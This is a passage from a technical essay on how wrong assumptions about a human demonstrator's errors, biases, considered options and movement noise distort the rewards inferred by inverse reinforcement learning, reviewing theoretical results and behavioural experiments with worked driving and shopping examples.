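A learner can also go wrong when everyone follows the Boltzmann model, if it mistakes two people for one. Suppose two drivers both have a β of 0.545. The first takes the motorway on nineteen mornings out of twenty, and the second takes the river road on nineteen out of twenty. The pooled record has twenty mornings on each road, so the log-odds are zero. The learner infers one driver who has no preference between the roads, although each driver would accept a delay of up to 5.4 minutes to take their preferred road.

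The pooled reward can also rank the roads in the wrong order. Suppose there is a third road that each person finds 2 minutes worse than their favourite. Each now takes their favourite on 72% of mornings, the third road on 24% and the other person's favourite on 4%. In the pooled record, the two favourites have 38% each and the third road has 24%, so the learner infers that the third road is 0.8 minutes worse than either. Averaged over the two people, it is 0.7 minutes better, because each person finds the other's favourite 5.4 minutes worse than their own. If the two share a lift to work, a planner using the pooled reward will reject the third road, even though it is the best compromise.

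A record of who drove each morning would solve this problem, since the learner could then give each person a separate reward term. Without that record, more data does not reduce the error.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study in general which mismatches are harmless. They call an assumed rule f robust to the person's real rule g if, with unlimited data, the reward inferred under f is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, give the same ranking of all policies. They also require that f gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that it can explain every policy g produces.

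Their main tool is a lemma. If f meets the first of these requirements, it is robust to a different rule g exactly when

g(r) = f(t(r)) for every reward r

where t is some transformation that turns each reward into an equivalent one. In other words, a wrong model does no harm when the real person behaves just as the model says someone with an equivalent reward would. Applying the lemma to the standard models gives these conditions:

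| Assumed model | Keeps the optimal policies if | Keeps the ranking of policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | The model is exactly right | Never, apart from trivial cases |
| Boltzmann | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

The optimality model is not robust to any error, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best in each state. If the actions the person takes in some state are not exactly the best ones, the learner infers the wrong set of best actions there.

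Epsilon-greedy demonstrators meet the condition for the Boltzmann model if ε is between 0 and 1 and they divide their deliberate choices evenly between tied actions. If two roads are equally good but a driver always deliberately chooses the left one, the learner will infer that the right one is worse.

The condition holds for almost any random slip but fails for consistent mistakes. A satisficing driver may usually take a mediocre road because it comes to mind first. A driver who likes the river usually takes the road that is best for them, which may not be the best under the shared reward. In both cases the most common action isn't the best one, and the learner will infer the wrong optimal policy.

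The inferred ranking of policies stays correct under much less misspecification. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the person's true β may differ from the assumed one, and may even depend on the reward, but it has to be the same in every state. An epsilon-greedy driver with two options at each junction acts like a Boltzmann driver whose β is high where the options differ little in value and low where they differ a lot. The learner can't fit this behavior with a single β, which is why the car in the example ranked a crash above two scratches.

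Even a wrong β is tolerable only if the learner can rescale the whole reward. If it has already fixed the penalty per minute at 1, it can't, and a wrong β will distort the rest of the reward, such as the bonus for the river.

The inferred reward is more sensitive to errors in the maximum causal entropy model than to errors in the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values. Suppose an epsilon-greedy driver with ε = 0.1 can go to work by a direct road or by a better road with forty junctions, each with four exits. The driver takes the better road 95% of the time, so a learner using the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1 infers that this road's soft Q-value is 2.94 higher. At each junction the driver takes the right exit with probability 0.925, and soft planning adds −ln 0.925 = 0.078 to the road's value because other exits are available. Ignoring discounting, forty junctions add 3.12, which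 is more than 2.94, so the learner infers that the direct road has the higher reward. A machine that optimises this reward without noise will take the direct road, which the driver takes only 5% of the time.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, under either definition of equivalence. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but they couldn't confirm this with an all-or-nothing test of equivalence.

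Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two rewards are. Their metric, called STARC, works in three steps:

1. Replace each reward by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
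3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that says anything at all is 0.5 away from a reward that is the same everywhere. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.)

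The choice between the motorway, the river road and the mountain pass can be treated as a task with one state and rewards of −17.6, −23 and −50. A Boltzmann learner that observes an epsilon-greedy driver correctly ranks the motorway first but infers that the river road and the pass are equally bad. By the metric, its inferred reward is 0.43 away from the true one, nearly as far as a flat reward would be.

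Skalse and Abate then prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner might infer a shaped reward with Φ = 1,000 on the river road, which gives 905 for turning onto it and −1,020 for driving along it. Under the assumed 0.91, the road is worth 905 − 928.2 = −23.2, the same as under the true reward, so the shaped reward fits the record equally well. Under the driver's real 0.9, the shaped reward makes the road worth 905 − 918 = −13. That is higher than the motorway's −17.6, so a machine that plans with this reward and the real discount factor will take the river road.

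The same limit applies to the transitions. A reward of −1,005 for reaching a clear motorway and 3,995 for reaching a jam averages −5 if jams happen on 20% of mornings, but 45 if they happen on 21%.

A third theorem concerns small changes in behaviour rather than in a parameter. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by almost the maximum distance of 1. The proof uses tiny rewards. With β = 1, a driver who loses 0.001 per minute takes the motorway on 50.1% of mornings, and one who gains 0.001 per minute takes it on 49.9%. It would take an enormous number of mornings of data to tell these two drivers apart, even though they want opposite things.

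These results don't contradict the earlier guarantee for the Boltzmann model, which covers only the optimal policies, and only demonstrators whose most common action is always the best one. The distance covers the whole ranking of policies, and the small changes in behaviour include some that make a worse action the most common, as when the best action's frequency falls from 50.1% to 49.9%. Where the two papers overlap, they agree that a wrong β is harmless but a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions are not.

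How worrying the 2024 results are depends on how likely the bad cases are. Robustness is defined by the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break it. The examples above need either huge rewards that cancel out or a person who is nearly indifferent. In the longer version of this work, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the third theorem is a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice, and suggest setting a minimum size for the reward. Similarly, a learner that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. But any such restriction adds an assumption that the true reward has to satisfy.

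*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses restrictions of this kind. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited size, and lets the learner choose which of several environments the demonstrator acts in next. Behaviour in different environments removes much of the ambiguity from shaping. The loss from using the learnt reward in the worst of these environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the assumed model, the guarantee still holds with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors. This result is much more encouraging, but mainly for demonstrators who are close to optimal, because a large, consistent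 mistake adds a large error that further rounds don't remove.

### A condition that keeps small errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but first prove a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards.

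Their example has actions between 0 and 1 and a reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which favours high actions when θ is near 1 and low actions when θ is near 0. Suppose the only recorded action is 0.9. A Boltzmann learner infers that θ is near 1. But the person may have a θ near 0 and an odd attraction to numbers very close to 0.9, choosing them a billion times more often than the Boltzmann model predicts for that θ. If the range of these numbers is narrow enough, its total probability is still tiny, so the person's policy is almost identical to the one the model predicts.

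Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded actions. They then prove a bound for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of every choice probability must curve downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change, so once raising a parameter has made an action less likely to be chosen, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and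 colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the assumption, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

The bound depends heavily on the size of c. For a Boltzmann choice between two roads, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the error rate at the largest gap the learner considers possible. If that gap is 5.4 minutes and β is 0.545, p is 5% and the factor 2/c is at least about 42. If the gap could be as large as the mountain pass's 32.4 minutes, 2/c is at least about 94 million. The bound is therefore weakest when one road could be much worse than the other.

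The bound also doesn't apply to epsilon-greedy demonstrators. Their choice probabilities stay the same as the reward changes until a different action becomes best, so there is no curvature and no positive c. This is consistent with the example of the scratch and the crash, where the learner's error has no upper limit.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the transitions or the discount factor. For the discount factor, the limit is

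2AR|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. At first sight, this conflicts with Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorem that any error in the discount factor can be very harmful. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward. Potential shaping changes no choice probability, so if the learner allows it, the log-likelihood is flat in some directions and c is zero.

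Skalse and Abate object to that assumption because it fails in most real tasks. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, since two rewards can be very close and still rank every policy in opposite orders, as with the drivers who lose and gain 0.001 per minute. Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the theorem's scope, but the theorem still holds for tasks where only a few well-identified numbers are unknown.

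In each experiment, the learner had to infer one unknown number. In three grid worlds, it was the reward at a goal, and a smaller reward at a waypoint tempted the demonstrator to stop early. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. In a version of Lunar Lander, the unknown was the location of the landing pad, and the pilots either misjudged the engines or were still in training. In all these experiments, small divergences between the assumed model and the demonstrator led to small reward errors, which grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

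Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the players was a mixture of this imitation policy and a near-optimal one, and the researchers gradually increased the imitation policy's share. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as that share grew. This is good evidence that a model can be improved without sudden failures along the way, but each change in this experiment moved the model directly toward the imitation policy. A researcher who adds one known bias and leaves out another may not see the same steady improvement.

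*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a more general treatment of demonstrators who are still learning. If the reward learner assumes only that the demonstrator's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero, the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't generally reveal how they rank the worse actions. Assuming Boltzmann choice gives general bounds on the error. The weaker assumption is safer, but it doesn't settle the trade-offs that a reward learner gets wrong when it assumes Boltzmann choice and the demonstrator is epsilon-greedy.

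### Biases that help if the learner knows them

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares the harm from a wrong model with the effect of the bias itself. The researchers simulated their demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and inferring it would require the same kind of assumptions they were testing.

Each bias changes one part of the calculation of a state's value. For example, a short-sighted planner looks only a few steps ahead, and an optimistic one exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random tasks with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. A Bayesian learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.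 Lower is better, and a uniform guess scores ln 64 = 4.16.

When the learner knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could, at some strength, make a demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist, followed by one who treated likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable, and then by a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10.

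A driving simulation shows how a bias can help reward inference. The driver had to merge into traffic under one of four possible rewards, each placing a different value on speed. Assigning equal probability to all four rewards gives a score of ln 4 = 1.386.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
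| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

(The similarity comes from a second IRL algorithm, which gives a single best estimate.) Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing about it. Short-sighted drivers who valued speed highly left the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merged, so the learner could infer the reward from what they did.

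The results reversed when the learner assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 and the person had some other bias. In the random tasks, inference was often so poor that the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. Suppose a person plans only four steps ahead, and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. The learner assumes that the person considered both rewards, and infers that the nearby one can't be much smaller.

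Some of this harm comes from overconfidence. A Boltzmann learner with β = 0 treats every choice as random, so it keeps its prior and can't do worse than that. The fixed β of 10 made the learner draw strong conclusions from choices that didn't support them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grid worlds with four simulated demonstrators, ranging from random to optimal. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one, and overall a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to human comparisons of a language model's answers, lowering β for those that a known bias has probably affected so that they count for less. This limits the damage from the bias but also discards whatever the biased choices could have revealed.

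Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model often did much better than the Boltzmann model. In many cases, knowing the type of bias and guessing its strength was enough. A learner that modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting, when the demonstrator actually planned only a limited number of steps ahead, also beat the Boltzmann learner. This supports the optimistic view of Hong and colleagues, although the learner in these tests started with a roughly correct description of the demonstrator's bias.

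*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the sensitivity results as a reason not to assume any model of the demonstrator, and instead trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The system needs training examples in which the reward is known. These are easy to produce with simulated demonstrators but hard to get from real people, whose rewards are hard to know. Chan and colleagues used simulations for the same reason.

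### Options the person never had

A learner that correctly models how a person chooses can still infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

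Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four grid worlds where a robot had to infer the cost of lava and of time from one demonstrated route. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The typical regret was zero, because the error was usually too small to change the best route, but the averages differed greatly:

| Best route available to | The robot's list of options | Mean regret |
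|---|---|---|
| Person and robot's list | Overlapped with the person's | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Included all of the person's and more | 0.228 |
| Robot's list only | Overlapped with the person's | 2.059 |

The regret once reached 24.7 in the last case, where the person may have had only bad routes and picked the least bad. If that route was the worst on the robot's list, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

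Some errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. They suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, which lowers the risk of inferring the opposite reward but makes the mistake with the peanuts more likely. In a fifth grid world, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666 because the robot's list included one extra route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

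## What experiments show about how people deviate

The harm from using a wrong demonstrator model depends on how real people deviate from the best action. The four models predict different deviations, so an experimenter can test them by changing the choice people face and seeing how their mistakes change.

### Predictions that separate the models

If route C closes for the driver who chose route A on 70 trips, B on 20 and C on 10, the Boltzmann model predicts odds of 3.5 to 1 for A over B, which puts B's share of trips at 22.2%. The epsilon-greedy model predicts almost the same share, 22.5%. Doubling every reward squares the Boltzmann odds to 12.25 to 1 and cuts B's share to 7.5%, but it doesn't change the epsilon-greedy prediction. After about 27 to 37 trips with doubled rewards, depending on which model is right, the record would typically be 20 times more likely under the right model than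 under the wrong one.

A satisficer's choices depend on the order of search. Suppose a driver cares only about price and will pay 181 cents for petrol but not 189. The driver stops at the 181-cent station if the expensive stations come first, and at the 170-cent station if the cheap ones do. What the driver accepts also depends on the aspiration level L.

A personal taste makes a driver deviate in the same direction week after week, but the deviation can stop suddenly when the stakes change. The driver who enjoys the river road as much as saving eight minutes takes it every morning, because its Q-value of −15.8 is higher than the motorway's −17.6. If every minute matters twice as much but the value of the view stays the same, the Q-values become −38.8 for the river road and −35.2 for the motorway, so this driver switches to the motorway.

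| Change | Boltzmann | Epsilon-greedy | Satisficing | Person-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stakes double | Odds of the better option are squared | Same error rate | No change if L doubles too | No change if the personal part doubles too; otherwise the shared reward counts for more |
| Options come in reverse order | No change | No change | Different choice if several options are acceptable | No change |
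| L rises | No change | No change | Longer search | No change |
| Same question a week later | Answer changes mostly when the options are close in value | Answer changes equally often on every question | Same answer if L and the search order are the same | Same answer |

In practice, doubling the stakes is a confounded test because it may also make people more careful, which would raise β or lower the slip rate. Many experiments therefore mix easy and hard questions in one session and compare the error rates. The experimenter also has to know the difference in value between two options without inferring it from the choices under test.

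### Are costly mistakes rarer?

Economists have studied these deviations mostly by asking people to choose between two lotteries, such as a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $25. They call a constant error rate a "tremble". Their main alternative adds random noise to the difference in value between the two lotteries, so errors become rarer as the difference grows. The Boltzmann model is one version of this alternative.

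Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, analysed several thousand choices from 23 data sets using trembles, which assume a constant error rate. They made this assumption to compare theories of what people value in a lottery, so their results are not evidence that errors happen at a constant rate.

Carbone and Hey (1999) tested the assumption in *Which Error Story is Best?*, using data on 80 people who answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart. For each person, they combined each of the two accounts of error, constant error and added noise, with nine theories of how people value lotteries. After a penalty for extra parameters, the constant-error versions generally fitted better, but the results differed sharply between people. For one person, all nine constant-error versions beat all nine added-noise versions, while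 for another, eight of the best nine versions used added noise. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one account that suits everyone would be "seriously misleading".

The scoring probably favoured the constant-error model, which only had to predict whether an answer was a mistake, while the added-noise model had to assign a probability to each possible answer (left, right or indifferent). How much this matters depends on how often people said they were indifferent. The classification also wasn't stable. When Carbone and Hey assumed that people care only about average winnings, added noise fitted better for 28 people in the first session and 40 in the second, so at least 12 of the 80 people changed category within days.

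Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, added a third possibility, random preferences, in which a person's tastes vary from one question to the next but each choice perfectly follows the person's tastes at that moment. This resembles a person-specific reward term that changes between questions. In data from two samples of 46 people, the best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble, and trembles became rarer as people gained experience.

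Random preferences help with a known weakness of added noise. When one lottery pays slightly more than another whatever happens, added noise predicts frequent mistakes because the difference in value is small, but people rarely choose the worse lottery. A model in which only tastes vary predicts that they never choose it, because no taste for money favours it. Adding a small tremble can explain the few exceptions. A Boltzmann learner could make the corresponding error with demonstrations. If a driver always avoids a road that is one minute longer and has no advantages, the learner will infer that the road is much worse than it is.

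### Sixteen per cent or less than one

Newer evidence suggests more clearly that errors depend on value. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) gave 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, showing each pair four times, interspersed with the others. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so they could calculate the difference in value between two lotteries for that student without using the choices they wanted to explain.

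Students failed to choose the same lottery all four times in 50.5% of cases when the two lotteries were close in value, and in 1.5% when they were far apart. The average for the other 30 pairs, most of which were in between, was 16.2%.

No single error rate can produce this pattern. If a person picks the wrong lottery with probability e each time, the chance that four answers don't all agree is

1 − e⁴ − (1 − e)⁴

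Working backwards, the error rate was about 16% for the close pairs and 0.4% for the distant ones. A slip rate of 0.1, like the one Christiano and colleagues assumed for comparisons of video clips, means a 5% error rate between two options, and predicts disagreement in 18.5% of cases on every pair. The average over all 37 pairs was 18.8%. Anyone who checked only the average would think that the assumption was right, although it is far too low for close pairs and far too high for distant ones. (Contractors who judge one clip after another may slip more often than students who are choosing for money.)

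The effect is clear on average, but the estimated difference in value explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency across individual students and pairs. These results support the Boltzmann model's prediction that errors become rarer as the difference grows, but they don't show that the odds follow its exact formula.

Choices with objectively correct answers show the same pattern. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, found that errors increased gradually as the options' expected values came closer together, even when attitudes to risk made no difference to the right answer. People also took longer to decide when the values were close. Decision times could therefore be useful in IRL, because if a demonstrator always takes the better road but hesitates at one junction, the hesitation may show that the options there are nearly equal.

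Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also tested other economists' recent proposal that people choose inconsistently because they want to randomise. Students could choose an urn with four balls, each marked with one of the two lotteries, and so set the odds in steps of 25%. They chose an urn containing both lotteries 945 times. If students had earlier answered inconsistently to get their preferred mixture, their four answers to the repeated question should have reflected it. The answers matched the mixture exactly in only 15% of these cases, whereas independent draws with the preferred odds would have matched in about 41%. In more than 60% of the cases, the student had given the same answer all four times.

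In a second experiment, with 225 people, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved the payoffs in some pairs and offered a free coin flip as a third option. This reverses the doubling test, but measures requests for a coin flip instead of mistakes. People took the coin flip on 4.66% of full-stakes pairs and 5.48% of half-stakes pairs. The change is in the direction value-dependent choice would suggest, but tiny. A third experiment sometimes charged for the coin flip. People then took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never paid for one. Some people like to randomise, but this doesn't seem to explain most inconsistent choices.

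*Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, proposes that people mix noisy comparison of values with simple shortcuts, and reports two experiments that support this. If people do choose this way, a model that includes only noise will wrongly treat a shortcut as a preference whenever the shortcut consistently favours one option.

In all these experiments, people see both options and their payoffs side by side, whereas a driver at a junction has to estimate what lies down each road. The driver's errors depend on the gap in value that the driver perceives between the roads, which can be quite different from the gap between the Q-values that the learner calculates.

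### Slips that respond to reward

The most direct support for the epsilon-greedy model comes from perception experiments. An animal hears or sees a signal and has to report, for example, whether it came mostly from the left or the right. Errors become rarer as the signal gets clearer but often don't disappear. Researchers call the remaining errors lapses and have usually blamed inattention or clumsy movement, which is how the epsilon-greedy model treats slips.

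In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) changed the size or probability of the reward for one action to test whether rats' lapses came from inattention alone. Only the lapses associated with that action changed. If inattention alone caused lapses, the change in reward shouldn't have affected any of them.

Pisupati and colleagues explain this as exploration. A rat that isn't sure how much reward each action brings will sometimes try the action that looks worse. But the Boltzmann formula can also produce a selective change. If a wrong answer brings no reward, the two actions differ in value by the reward for going right whenever the signal clearly points right. Raising that reward makes errors rarer on those trials and has no effect when the signal clearly points left. The result is therefore evidence against slips that occur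 regardless of reward, but it doesn't by itself show that the rats were exploring.

*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* gives separate evidence, from two monkeys, that lapses come from exploration. The monkeys tended to learn more in sessions with more lapses, whereas they should have learnt less if the lapses came from fatigue. Learning was measured by how strongly the outcome of one choice affected the next, and its correlation with lapses was 0.49 over 89 sessions.

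Other apparent lapses may depend on what happened on earlier trials. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* analyses data from 152 rats, averaging about 37,500 trials each. The rats heard clicks from both sides and had to turn towards the side with more. A rat that starts each trial leaning towards one side because of earlier outcomes can appear to lapse at random, although its errors are partly predictable.

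Lapses can also come in stretches. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switch between several states of performance while judging sounds or images. The experiment encouraged switching by letting the mice run on a wheel and leaving long gaps between trials, so that they ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes the usual method for finding such states, which assumes that the animal is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own decision rule. An algorithm then estimates the rules, the chance of switching between states, and the likely state on each trial.

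The difference matters even if the overall error rate is the same. A driver who makes the wrong turn 1% of the time when alert and 41% of the time when drowsy, and who is drowsy a tenth of the time, has an overall error rate of 5%. After a mistake, there is an 82% chance that this driver is drowsy. If the drowsiness lasts until the next turn, the chance of another mistake is 34%, compared with 5% for a driver with a constant error rate. A learner that assumes independent slips treats ten bad turns on a drowsy morning as ten separate pieces of evidence against the true reward, and could easily conclude that the driver wanted to go that way.

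It is unclear how far the results for animals apply to human demonstrators. The animals had to learn over many trials which actions were rewarded, so they had good reason to explore. An experienced driver already knows the roads and has less reason to explore. A novice with a joystick is in much the same position as the animals, and their early recordings may contain many actions they took just to see what would happen.

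Some evidence suggests that people differ in their slip rates. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, measured how consistent people's choices were and then had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. More consistent people made fewer mistakes in carrying out their intended strategies. This supports giving each demonstrator a separate β or slip rate, and it suggests that a learner might estimate how careful someone is from one task and use the estimate in another.

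### Watching people search

Experimenters can't test satisficing from final choices alone unless they know the order in which people searched the options. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) therefore recorded people's provisional choices in *Search and Satisficing*. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. Everyone prefers more money, so the largest amount was the best option, but finding it took effort.

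In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12, or 17% of the most they could have earned. In the main experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes and could change their selection whenever they liked. They were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch whenever they found a better one.

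The results fit Simon's account in two ways. When students switched, they usually moved to a more valuable option, as they would if they worked out the value of one option at a time and kept the best. They also tended to continue when their current option was worth less than a certain amount, which corresponds to the aspiration level L, and to stop when it was worth more. Caplin and colleagues estimated L for each type of list. The rule correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple options and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for random stopping.

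Caplin and colleagues also fitted a rival model to the same students' choices, in which people look at every option but misjudge the values. They drew the errors from an extreme-value distribution, which makes this the Boltzmann model, with a separate β for each type of list.

| Options | Operations in each | Estimated L | Actually missed the best | Boltzmann prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
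| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

The Boltzmann model underestimates how often students failed to choose the best option, especially from long lists of complicated options. For those lists, it predicts an average loss of $2.48, but students lost an average of $8.30. Errors large enough to explain the final choices should also have made students switch to worse options more often than they did.

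This is good evidence against a Boltzmann model that assumes people have considered every option, but value-dependent noise is still useful. Caplin and colleagues let L vary randomly around its average, which made students most likely to break the rule when an option's value was close to that average. They considered a constant tremble, with the same chance of error at every value, implausible here because neither intuition nor their data supported the idea that small errors are as rare as large ones.

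Search order also affected the outcome. About 53% of the students searched from top to bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down the screen. A learner that did not account for search order would infer that these students prefer options near the top.

The students' aspiration levels (L) don't look like the result of exact calculation. When people know how the values are distributed, the best rule is to keep searching until the expected gain from examining one more option equals the cost of examining it. The best L then depends on that cost but not on the length of the list. In the ordinary version of the task, the estimated L for simple options was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. If people value money in proportion to its amount, these figures imply that examining an option costs them about 32 cents in the shorter list and about 6 cents in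 the longer one, even though both involve the same kind of arithmetic. It seems more likely that the students used a rule of thumb and expected more from longer lists. A learner therefore can't assume that an L measured in one setting holds in another.

### Satisficing outside the laboratory

Real shoppers seem to follow the rule less closely. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for cases where researchers can observe the search. First, people should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at all of them. Second, they should be less likely to keep searching after finding a good option.

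De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, examined both kinds of evidence in a large set of browsing and purchase records. Shoppers went back to earlier shops in ways that the standard model of one-at-a-time search doesn't allow, and the prices they had seen didn't affect whether they kept looking. The records fit better with a model in which people decide in advance how many shops to visit and then buy from the best of them. The standard model assumes that shoppers know the distribution of prices. Simon didn't assume this, but a fixed aspiration level is also hard to reconcile with these findings.

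*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) reports an eye-tracking study. People were good at choosing the best of the items they had seen, but which items they saw first was unrelated to value. Their rule for stopping combined features of optimal search and satisficing. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. If this is typical, the Boltzmann model may work well once the learner knows which options the person looked at, and the main difficulty is finding that out.

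Demonstrations rarely include this information, although a navigation app might log the routes it displayed. *A Satisficing Choice Model* shows how a learner could use such data. Its model fits search and choice jointly and requires a product to be acceptable on every attribute that matters, just as Simon's job-seeker refuses a job in a bad climate at any salary.

### Noise in the movement itself

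When people demonstrate a task with a joystick or by guiding a robot arm, they can choose the right action and still carry it out badly. Experiments on human movement have found that this noise grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the signal that drives the muscles. In one dimension, a simple version is

next position = current position + u + c·u·η

where u is the intended movement, c sets the amount of noise and η is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

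This error grows with how hard the person moves, whereas in the two standard noise models it either stays constant or shrinks automatically when a mistake would be more serious. People can reduce it only by moving more gently. With c = 0.1, a single push of 10 centimetres has a typical error of 1 centimetre, while ten separate pushes of 1 centimetre have a combined typical error of √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32 centimetres.

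A careful person therefore slows down near a fragile object. A learner that does not model movement noise may mistakenly infer that the person dislikes speed or effort, just as it mistakenly inferred a preference from the cliff walker's detour.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, build this noise into the inference of costs, which are rewards with the opposite sign. Their method also allows for the person's imperfect perception of where their hand is. It works as follows:

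1. Choose trial values for the unknown costs, such as the cost of effort.
2. Calculate the best way to move for somebody who has those costs and plans around their own noise.
3. Follow the recorded movement step by step, keeping a probability distribution over where the person believed their hand to be.
4. Use that distribution to calculate how probable the next recorded position is, and adjust the costs to make the whole recording as probable as possible.

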